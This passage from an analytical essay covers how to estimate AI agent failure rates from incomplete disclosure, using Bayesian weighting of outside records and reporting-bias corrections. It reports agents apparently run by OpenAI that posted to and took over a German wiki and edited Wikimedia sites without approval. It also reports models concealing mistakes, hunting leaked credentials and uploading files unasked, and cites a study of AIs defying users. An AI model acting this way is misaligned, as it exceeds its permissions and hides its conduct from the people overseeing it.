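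That statement was believable despite the secrecy, because hiding a nuclear explosion on a crowded airbase would be almost impossible. Silence about near misses was much weaker evidence, because many close calls don't make the official list, as Schlosser notes in an interview for the National Security Archive.

Counts of drone crashes have the same problem with definitions. In 2014 the Washington Post used records requests to show that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, including dozens that the public had not known about. The newspaper combined the military's two most serious classes of accident. Only 194 crashes were in the top class, in which the drone was a total loss or the damage reached $2 million. The newspaper's total would therefore be more than twice an official count of the top class even if the military had hidden nothing.

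The newspaper could count the crashes because the military routinely investigates serious accidents. Classified files may therefore be more complete than the records of a company that avoids writing down its failures.

### What OpenAI did not disclose about the wiki

In the case of OpenAI's agents and the German wiki, the public learned of a failure long after the company apparently did. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents' first successful post came on May 24, 2026. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on September 4, which was 75 days after those visits. OpenAI confirmed the episode the following day. (These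 dates imply about a month of posting, not the two months that Nolan reported.)

The network visits are only circumstantial evidence of when OpenAI knew, but they fit the accounts of the unnamed employees who spoke to Reuters. According to Nolan, those employees also alleged that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which an AI system departs from what people intended, as a research subject to cover in technical publications. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. If that account is right, the chance that OpenAI would disclose a failure promptly depended on which department handled it.

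The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept a history of its edits. Few places where agents work keep such a public record. Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept discovering new ones, and Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation announced on October 5 that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated, but no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data.

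These discoveries raised the number of known failures without any change in how often agents failed. The roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki added only one entry to the AI Incident Database, because *Incident 1668* covers all of them.

After this episode, a forecaster should treat OpenAI's silence as weaker evidence that no serious failure has occurred. Suppose the forecaster had thought it equally likely that the company discloses 80% or 20% of the serious failures it knows about. A failure is four times as likely to go undisclosed at the 20% rate, so the forecaster should now give that rate an 80% probability. The expected disclosure rate falls from 50% to 32%.

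Counting the Hugging Face breach as a disclosed failure would raise the estimate back to 50%. But Hugging Face, as a victim, could have announced the breach itself, so OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of whether the company reports failures that nobody else is likely to report. The lower estimate is a better fit for failures that only OpenAI can see.

A refusal to answer a direct question can be stronger evidence than ordinary silence. After the breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that the company had refused to answer. A company that knew of none could easily have said so, although cautious lawyers might advise against answering either way. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that developers should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events.

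### OpenAI's reporting framework

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the voluntary disclosure framework that OpenAI published on September 16. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, will take longer. Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can also delay the details, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice first. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

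A case like the wiki, which belonged to someone else, could therefore end up on the slowest track. The company also still makes the final decision.

The first six reports cover behaviour such as concealing mistakes, searching for leaked credentials and uploading files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI says it observed this behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest event to October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI may have noticed that event late, and a publication deadline doesn't help with failures that nobody has noticed.

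All six reports came from training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), so they don't measure how often agents fail for customers. One report covers 27 separate instances and another covers two, so the number of reports isn't the number of failures. A forecaster also shouldn't hold the six reports against OpenAI when comparing it with a developer that publishes none, because that would penalise openness, as it would with METR's list of agent incidents.

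Before 2026, even this much was unusual. In a review of company practices in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Several of these companies published reports about criminals and foreign governments misusing their models. Those reports are useful, but they embarrass a company less because someone else is to blame.

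### Who can read mandatory reports?

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce the fear of liability. Under the EU's code of practice, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Providers of high-risk systems report under a different article of the AI Act, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), so neither set of reports would be complete by itself.

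The public does not receive these reports, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in them. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline. It isn't certain that a deadline applied. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code was written for security breaches and serious harm, and that the episode fits neither category cleanly.

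In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can pass these reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary could eventually provide a total, but no one will be able to use it to calculate a particular developer's failure rate.

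The total would also leave out events like the wiki episode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover them.

### Failures of military AI

State classification and commercial confidentiality often both apply to military AI, because private companies supply much of it. There appears to be no public count of its failures that also records how much the systems were used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Public knowledge comes mainly from leaks and from investigations of a few conspicuous accidents.

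One leaked figure resembles an audit result. +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong in about 10% of cases. The officers said the figure came from a manual check of several hundred cases. If the check covered 300 randomly chosen cases, chance alone would leave a range of about 7% to 14% for the true error rate. The larger uncertainty is that no outsider could examine the sample or the definition of an error. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

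Official investigations have covered some older automated weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries, which used highly automated software but not modern AI, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three aircrew. Both governments had to explain those deaths to their own forces and to the families. A mistaken strike in a place that investigators and journalists can't reach would be much less likely to become public, so the absence of reports of such strikes is almost no evidence of reliability.

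### What a secretive organisation could offer instead

An organisation can often reveal its failure rate without revealing its secrets. It could let an auditor publish the definition of failure, the exposure, the number of confirmed failures, and the result of checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the earlier example of a million sessions with about 1,100 failures, the auditor could publish all of this without identifying a customer or describing a vulnerability.

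A military may be unable to publish even the exposure, because the number of missions is secret. It could give the full figures to reviewers with security clearance and let them publish only the rate, or it could report to a legislative committee. It could also deposit dated copies of its incident logs with an outside body, to be opened after a fixed period. If later officials changed the definition of an accident, historians could still see which events the change had removed.

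Independent reviewers can find failures that no total includes, but the value of their access depends on its terms. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine it. According to Nolan, OpenAI set the terms, limited the scope to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and, according to Mowshowitz, the wiki episode. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for future access, which gives them a reason not to press too hard.

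The likelihood ratio can help measure how much evidence a review provides. In the earlier example, an unreliable system would have had two serious failures on average, and an absence of reports favoured reliability by 1.1 to 1 when 5% of failures were reported. If reviewers who had a 50% chance of finding each failure found none, the ratio would rise to about 2.7 to 1. A review confined to one week out of a year would barely change the ratio, however thorough the reviewers were. Reviewers should therefore choose which periods and sessions to examine, and be free to publish their findings without the company's approval.

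Confidential audits would also restore some of the pressure to disclose that liability removes. If several developers accept audits that protect their trade secrets and limit their legal exposure, a rival offered the same terms has fewer innocent reasons to refuse. If it does refuse, buyers could reasonably assume that its failure rate is higher than average.

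## Which other domains should count as evidence, and how much?

Suppose a company's new agent pays suppliers' invoices, one per session. An accountant checks its first 5,000 payments and finds that three went to the wrong supplier. That is 600 per million, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,450. The payment software that the agent replaced made 20 such mistakes in a million payments. A forecaster has to decide how much those million payments should count in estimating the agent's failure rate.

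The agent belongs to many classes. It is a program that pays invoices, an agent that uses a particular model, a recent product of a particular vendor, and a replacement for a human clerk. Each class has its own failure rate, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who discussed it in the 1930s and 1940s, recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That advice is of little help with a new agent, because the narrowest class is its own 5,000 sessions.

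Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, since they still have to choose which facts about the case to take into account. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. A forecaster should therefore state what each failure rate is conditional on, such as "for invoice agents whose payments nobody reviews".

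### The case for reference classes, and a criticism

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applies an idea that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s. People tend to be too optimistic when they forecast a project from its own details, an approach called the inside view. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast.

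Kahneman once worked on a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how similar projects had gone. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

In Flyvbjerg's remedy, the forecaster finds a class of similar past cases, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution. The class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The method pulls the forecaster's own guess towards the average of the class. This is useful for judging agents because a vendor who estimates a failure rate by reasoning about its safeguards is taking the inside view, and also has a commercial interest in a low estimate.

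Some AI forecasters object that people use this evidence to support much weaker arguments. A forecaster can choose whichever reference class gives a convenient answer, call the result "the outside view", and dismiss anyone who argues from the details. The experiments that support using reference classes mostly involved predicting one more case of a familiar kind. These critics propose treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another.

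Defenders of reference classes reply that every forecasting method leaves room for wishful choices. Forecasting tournament questions also have many possible reference classes, and forecasters who use reference classes still tend to do well. People who abandon them may fall back on reasoning from the details of each case, which could be worse.

The critics have the stronger case for AI agents. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not predict outcomes more extreme than any of them. Payment programs resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI agent, so they fail the critics' test. An earlier version of the same agent would probably pass. Failing the test is a reason to give a class less weight, but the class can still provide some evidence by analogy.

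### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate class | Task | Supervision | Consequences of failure | Quality of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the agent | Nearly the same | Usually the same | The same | Often good, but private |
| Other AI agents | Varies widely | Often close review | Trivial to severe | Mostly reports without exposure |
| Driverless cars | Very different | Nobody at the wheel | Injury and death | The best public record, with mileage for some companies |
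| AI medical devices | Usually narrow, such as reading scans | Usually a clinician | Injury or a missed illness | Reports to regulators, mostly without the number of uses |
| Ordinary software | Same job, fixed rules | Usually little | The same | Often good logs |
| Human workers | Same job, similar freedom | Managers and auditors | The same | Good where auditors sample the work |

Earlier versions are usually the best match, within the limits described in the section on clean records. Other agents that use the same model may be a worse match than they seem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that two such agents can have radically different failure profiles because of their safeguards, prompts and setting. It also describes an attempt to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age, where the results varied dramatically between developers.

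Ordinary software that does the same job as an agent usually gives the same output for the same input. It also has a limited purpose, whereas an agent accepts open-ended instructions. The old program's 20 mistakes might come from outdated account numbers, but none would come from hidden text in an invoice telling it to pay an attacker, because the program could not follow such an instruction.

Human clerks can be tricked too, so their record covers more of the ways an agent can fail. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that a company doesn't change how all its clerks think at once, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide. Human records also go out of date. The death rate among anaesthesia patients fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to about one in 100,000, so a forecaster who compared a machine with the 1970s rate would set the standard ten times too low.

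The cost of a failure often carries over to AI agents better than its frequency does. A $5,000 payment to the wrong supplier costs about the same whether a clerk or an agent made it. The forecaster can therefore use the typical loss from the clerks' record with little adjustment, while giving little weight to how often the clerks made mistakes. The exception is a failure that an agent can repeat hundreds of times before anyone notices.

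Driverless cars have the best public record, but their task is the least similar. Their crash rates should get no weight in the estimate because they are measured per mile, and there is no sensible way to convert miles into invoices. The methods do transfer, and Pan and colleagues propose applying the same statistical models to agents, with hours of work or tool calls in place of miles. However, they say that their analysis of driverless cars is not evidence about agents' memory or how agents behave in groups.

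AI medical devices are a useful comparison for an agent that prepares work for an expert to approve. Their record depends partly on the clinicians who catch mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to an agent that pays invoices by itself. Reporting of harm in medicine is also often very incomplete, as the drug studies showed.

### Counting an outside case as a fraction of a case

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the *power prior* in 2000 as a way to use outside data without trusting it fully. The analyst calculates the likelihood of the outside data, which is the probability of that data at each possible failure rate, and raises it to the power of a chosen weight between 0 and 1.

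For counts, this has a simple result. The Poisson likelihood used earlier for *x* failures in *n* sessions, *r*^*x* · e^(−*nr*), becomes *r*^(*wx*) · e^(−*wnr*) at weight *w*, which is the likelihood of *wx* failures in *wn* sessions. Each outside case therefore counts as a fraction of a case, and the earlier rule for adding records together gives:

> estimated rate = (own failures + weight × outside failures) ÷ (own sessions + weight × outside sessions)

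This version adds no other prior. For the invoice agent, with 3 failures in 5,000 sessions of its own and 20 in a million from the old software, it gives:

| Weight on the old software | Estimated failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 14 to 33 |
| 10% | 48 | 15 to 98 |
| 1% | 213 | 47 to 500 |
| 0% | 600 | 120 to 1,450 |

Giving other domains full weight produces a precise estimate that is almost certainly wrong. If the agent failed 23 times per million sessions, the chance of three or more failures in 5,000 sessions would be only about 1 in 4,400.

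Even a 1% weight is large here. In *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on these methods, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) multiply the weight by the size of the outside record to get the approximate *effective sample size* that the record contributes. One per cent of a million payments is 10,000, twice the size of the agent's own record. A forecaster should look at the effective sample size as well as the percentage, because a 1% weight sounds more cautious than it is.

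According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), any fixed weight in the power prior produces an optimal compromise, in a precise mathematical sense, between ignoring the outside data and pooling it fully. Because this is true of every fixed weight, the power prior doesn't determine which one to use.

### Correct first, discount second

Giving a biased record a low weight does not correct its bias. If the old software's 20 recorded mistakes are only those that suppliers complained about, and suppliers complained about one in ten, its true failure rate was 200 per million.

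Suppose a forecaster has no sessions from the agent yet and relies entirely on data from the old software. Giving that data less weight widens the 95% interval but leaves the estimate at 20 per million, a tenth of the true rate. The interval is 12 to 30 at full weight and about 2 to 56 at 10% weight. At 1% weight, its upper end is still only about 150.

Once the agent has sessions of its own, a lower weight does reduce the pull of the biased record, but only by relying more on the agent's short one. It's better to correct the outside record before discounting it. With one mistake in ten reported, the old software's million payments are worth 100,000 fully observed ones, so the corrected record is 20 failures in 100,000. The forecaster can then apply a 10% weight because the software works differently from an agent:

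| Treatment of the old software's record | What it contributes | Combined estimate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weight, no correction | 2 failures in 100,000 sessions | 48 |
| Correction for reporting, then 10% weight | 2 failures in 10,000 sessions | 333 |

Differences in definition also need adjusting for. If the old record counted every wrong payment but the forecaster cares only about those over $1,000, the forecaster should count only the share above that amount. The forecaster can estimate that share from a sample of the old cases. If nobody kept the amounts, the forecaster has to use a range of shares, and the final estimate should be wider as a result.

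Medical researchers make a similar distinction when they combine studies of uneven quality. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) separates a study's *rigour*, meaning its freedom from internal bias, from its *relevance* to the question. The paper reanalyses eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, only one of which was a randomised trial. It uses elicited opinion to describe the likely size and direction of each study's biases as probability distributions, then adjusts each study's result accordingly. Discounting alone would have widened the interval around the combined estimate without correcting any individual study. The adjustment moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, making the interval about 1.7 times as wide.

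*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that directly assigns a weight of 1 to randomised trials, 0.5 to studies based on patient registries, and 0.2 to case series. Each weight is the variance due to differences in relevance, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to the study's own flaws. A weight of 0.5 means that the flaws add as much variance as the differences in relevance, and 0.2 means that they add four times as much. The scheme assumes that the biases have already been corrected or that they average zero, but the bias from underreporting can't average zero because underreporting always lowers the count.

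Medicine also has measurements of typical biases. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites a study of 228 meta-analyses, which found that problems with randomisation and blinding exaggerated treatment effects by about 10% on average. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for AI failure records, so the correction has to come from an audit or from a wide prior on the reporting probability.

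Forecasters with detailed outside records can also remove poorly matched cases before they discount the rest. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an HIV drug trial had 183 patients and an earlier trial had 822. Matching the patients on characteristics such as age and immune-cell count left 103 from the earlier trial. If the invoice agent handles only domestic suppliers, the forecaster could drop the old software's payments to foreign suppliers.

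Matching accounts only for recorded characteristics. Chen and colleagues recommend discounting the outside data even after matching, because outcomes can drift over time for reasons the recorded characteristics don't explain. They also cite a simulation of one method that discounts each patient individually, in which adding more irrelevant outside patients eliminated the benefit of the relevant ones.

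### Choosing the weight before seeing the answer

A vendor who has seen the invoice results can choose a 10% weight and announce 48 failures per million, while a critic can choose zero and announce 600. Both choices are defensible, so the forecaster should fix the weight before opening the agent's own record.

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration summary of draft guidance, recommends that drug companies specify and justify their prior in advance. It also recommends that, when deciding how much outside data to use, companies consider the data's quality and relevance, the design of the studies that produced it, and whether data on individual patients are available. For AI agents, the equivalent of individual patient data would be access to individual sessions.

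One way to choose a weight is to say how far the agent's rate might differ from the rate of the outside class, once the corrections are done. A gamma prior worth *k* failures has a standard deviation of 1/√*k* times its mean. Chance variation in the outside count and the gap between the two systems both add to the uncertainty, which gives approximately:

> failures the outside record is worth = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ outside failures + gap²)

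If the forecaster expects a typical gap of 50% either way, the old software's 20 failures count as 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25), or about 3.3 failures. The weight is 3.3 ÷ 20, or 17%. If the expected gap is 100%, the weight falls to about 5%.

A much longer outside record barely helps. At the 50% gap, 2,000 failures instead of 20 would be worth about 4, so the weight would fall to 0.2%. The extra data reduce uncertainty about the old software's failure rate, but not about how closely the agent resembles that software.

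A company can estimate the gap from past model replacements. If it has changed its agent's model six times, it can compare each version's rate with the previous version's, after allowing for chance differences in the counts. It can also test which weight on the old versions' records would have best predicted each new version's rate. With only six changes the estimate will be rough, but it will be better than a weight chosen to help sell the agent.

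The analyst can instead give the weight its own prior and let the data update it, a method called the *normalized power prior*. The drawback is that, in large samples, the weight goes to zero if the two data sets differ at all, but doesn't go to one even if they match perfectly. Shen (2023) proves this in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* for a broad family of models that includes the Poisson model for counts. Pawel, Aust and Held make the second point in the title of their paper, *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022).

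The drop to zero does little harm, since an agent with a very long record hardly needs outside evidence. Short records are more of a problem. Three failures contain little information about how similar two systems are, so the result depends largely on the forecaster's prior for the weight.

### When outside evidence conflicts with the agent's own

Unlike a fixed weight, a *robust mixture prior* gives the outside record less influence when it disagrees badly with the agent's own record. The forecaster assigns part of the probability to a prior based on the outside record and the rest to a vague prior that doesn't use it. Each part then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's own record.

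Suppose the forecaster believes that the old software's 20 failures in a million are complete, and puts a 90% weight on them. The other 10% goes to a vague prior worth one failure in 1,000 sessions. The result after 5,000 sessions depends on how many failures the agent has:

| Agent's failures | Weight left on the old software | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 23 |
| 1 | 85% | 67 |
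| 2 | 27% | 370 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 660 |

With three failures, the outside record almost disappears from the estimate. (The result is above 600 because the vague prior adds its own imaginary failure.)

The vague prior needs care because a choice that seems neutral can greatly change the estimate. Treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely puts nearly all the probability on absurd rates such as 40%, so this prior predicts three failures in 5,000 very badly. The old software would then keep about 89% of the weight despite the conflict, and the estimate would fall to about 110 per million, a sixth of its previous value.

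The forecaster can test such choices on imaginary agents before using them. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a similar check on how a planned trial is likely to perform, and Ji (2026) counts this among the guidance's central demands in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. If an agent's true failure rate is 20 per million, the mixture in the table estimates about 28 on average, while a fixed 1% weight estimates 20. If the true rate is 600 per million, the mixture averages about 590 and the fixed weight 213.

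The mixture therefore does much better when the outside record is misleading and only slightly worse when it isn't. Its estimate can still be far too low. An agent with a true failure rate of 600 has a 20% chance of at most one failure in 5,000 sessions, and the estimate would then be 67 or lower.

The records can also agree when both are incomplete. If suppliers reported one mistake in ten under both systems, the two rates could match while both were ten times too low. The mixture would then put more weight on the outside record.

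### Using several classes at once

An analyst can use more than one class, because the power prior extends to several outside records, each with its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of such methods, also describes a version that estimates the weights together, so that what the analyst learns about one source informs the others.

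For the invoice agent, the forecaster might correct each record, write down an expected gap, and use the formula above to find the weights:

| Source | Corrected record | Expected gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the agent | 12 failures in 20,000 | 50% | 25% | 3 in 5,000 |
| Human clerks | 300 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5 in 5,000 |
| Old software | 20 in 100,000 | 100% | 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
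| The agent itself | 3 in 5,000 | None | 100% | 3 in 5,000 |

The contributions total 8.5 failures in 20,000 sessions, or 425 per million. The clerks have by far the longest record but supply only a quarter of those sessions.

Adding records together works when the classes roughly agree. If they disagree sharply, the combined record can produce a middling rate that fits none of them, with an interval that is too narrow. Suppose the forecaster thinks the agent is equally likely to resemble a class with 20 failures per million or one with 500. The average is 260, but the agent's rate is probably near either 20 or 500.

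It's better to keep both possible rates and use the agent's record to update how likely each one is. After 5,000 fully reported sessions without a failure, the lower rate is 11 times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to about 60 failures per million. A company that could not survive 500 failures per million should still plan for the 8% chance that the higher rate is correct.

Overlapping classes can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An earlier version of the invoice agent is also one of the "other AI agents", so its sessions should count only once. Different agents may also share a weakness because they use the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Ten agents that use the same model may therefore provide little more evidence about its weaknesses than one or two.

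## Do rising incident counts mean that AI is becoming less reliable?

A rising incident count doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming less reliable. The count also rises when people use AI more, or when they report more of its failures. The formula for expected reports splits the growth into three parts:

> growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in failure rate × growth in reporting probability

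Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seemed to defy its user or conceal what it was doing. They counted 65 incidents in the first month of their search, which began on October 12, 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended on March 12, 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. But the count would have grown just as much with no change in the failure rate if the use of agents had tripled and each failure had become 63% more likely to be posted.

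To allow for growing public interest, the researchers also tracked broader groups of posts. Possible reports of such behaviour, most of which they later rejected, rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. General interest therefore seems to explain only part of the increase. However, neither comparison measures how much people used agents, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use, or more attention to well-documented cases, could have contributed. The OECD's monitor also gave their study its own entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), which added to that monitor's count.

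### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling whether AI is becoming more harmful or only more widely used. The analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and what period to cover. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure separately for two periods.

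Direct measurements, such as official crash reports, are the best evidence. Without them, the analyst combines proxies or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst makes no estimate.

The trends in exposure and in harm per use, which is the failure rate here, determine the category:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
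| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish the direction of both trends, the result is *unclassifiable*. The categories describe only direction, so total harm can grow even when the trend is "mitigating".

### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

The figure given earlier of 2.4 million US conversations in which a chatbot mishandled thoughts of suicide or self-harm comes from this method, which Mengesha and colleagues used to compare 2024 with 2025. They built their estimates from proxies:

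| Proxy | Value |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
| Share of those users in the US | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots | Between about 60% and 75% |
| Share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Share of undesired responses | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

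The user figures imply that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million to 243 million over the two years. Applying the 0.15% rate gives roughly 4 million conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Applying the share of undesired responses to these totals gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Total harm therefore rose by two-thirds, but the harmful share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Someone who relied on the database alone could have concluded that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

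The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from the assumed shares of undesired responses. Those shares are based on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports tests on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use, so the estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations may be much too high. The trend could still be right if the tests overstated the failure rate by the same factor throughout.

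OpenAI's other figures support a fall but leave its size unclear. The company estimated that its new safeguards and updated model had cut undesired responses about self-harm by 65% in real use, close to the 60% cut implied by the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But when clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired answers, while the assumed shares imply 87% fewer. If the share had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed there, harm per conversation would have been about 29% lower in 2025 than in 2024, rather than 44% lower.

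### What the probabilities mean

The analyst expresses the uncertainty in each estimate as a factor *u*, such that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates, so the 95% range for harmful conversations in 2025 is 2 to 8 million. A computer repeatedly draws random values for all four quantities and classifies the results. The resulting probabilities were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

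With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14%, and changes by less than about 5% in the remaining 4%. Exposure rises in nearly all of them. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, assigns the resulting 68% to the named categories, and labels the other 31.6% "unclassifiable". The 31.6% is therefore not the chance that harm per conversation stayed level. A forecaster who wants the probability that it fell should use about 82%.

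That figure depends on uncertainty factors the researchers describe as rough. With a factor of 3 for harm, the published method would give about 39% mitigating and 49% unclassifiable. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but an error in the number of users would affect both estimates equally and cancel out when the analyst divides one by the other.

### When a reporting bias doesn't cancel out

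Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute counts because stable biases cancel out, though they acknowledge that the method of measurement must stay the same. If 1% of failures are reported in both years, twice as many reports mean twice as many failures. But if the share rises from 1% to 2%, reports double with no change in failures. A surge of media attention, a new reporting law or better monitoring can all change that share.

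English hospitals show how large the effect can be. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied a national reporting system that began in 2003. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1.09 million in a single year by 2013. The annual number grew more than thirtyfold, which is far more than the safety of care could plausibly have declined. The researchers attribute the growth to the government's emphasis on safety and to staff's willingness to report.

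Howell and colleagues also compared hospital trusts and found no significant relationship between reporting rates and death rates or patient satisfaction. Reporting rates were higher where staff said their employer encouraged reporting and lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.18), so the survey's measures of reporting culture explain only a small part of the differences in reporting rates. Even so, a regulator who treated a high reporting rate as a sign of danger would sometimes penalise hospitals for encouraging staff to report.

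Companies with AI agents may show a similar pattern. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, a survey by the communications company Sinch found that 74% of large companies had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, rising to 81% among those with the most mature governance. Sinch's chief product officer says these companies see failures sooner. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents or give them riskier work.

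Better reporting sometimes explains only part of a rise. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, recorded cases in which US air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close together rose by 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed most of the increase to new voluntary and automated reporting programmes. The Department of Transportation's auditors concluded in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) that reporting was not the only cause.

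One way to investigate such a disagreement is to look at places where detection changed less. According to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013), the centres that control high-altitude traffic had used automatic error detection for many years. A rise in reported errors at those centres would be stronger evidence that errors had increased than a rise at airport towers would be, because automatic detection was new at the towers.

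### A rule change in the driverless-car data

Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to driverless cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method gave a 91% probability that the trend was "mitigating".

But in June 2025, during the second year, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold and mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Mengesha and colleagues gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of 1.1, which is too small to account for these changes.

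If two-fifths of the 2025 miles came before the change, the true crash rate could have stayed level only if the new rule removed about 70% of later reports. A cut that large is possible, since the IIHS researchers judged that 78% of the earlier incidents they reviewed were too minor for people to report to the police. Comparing only crashes that both versions of the rule cover, such as those with an airbag deployment, would avoid the problem.

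### An index of incidents and use

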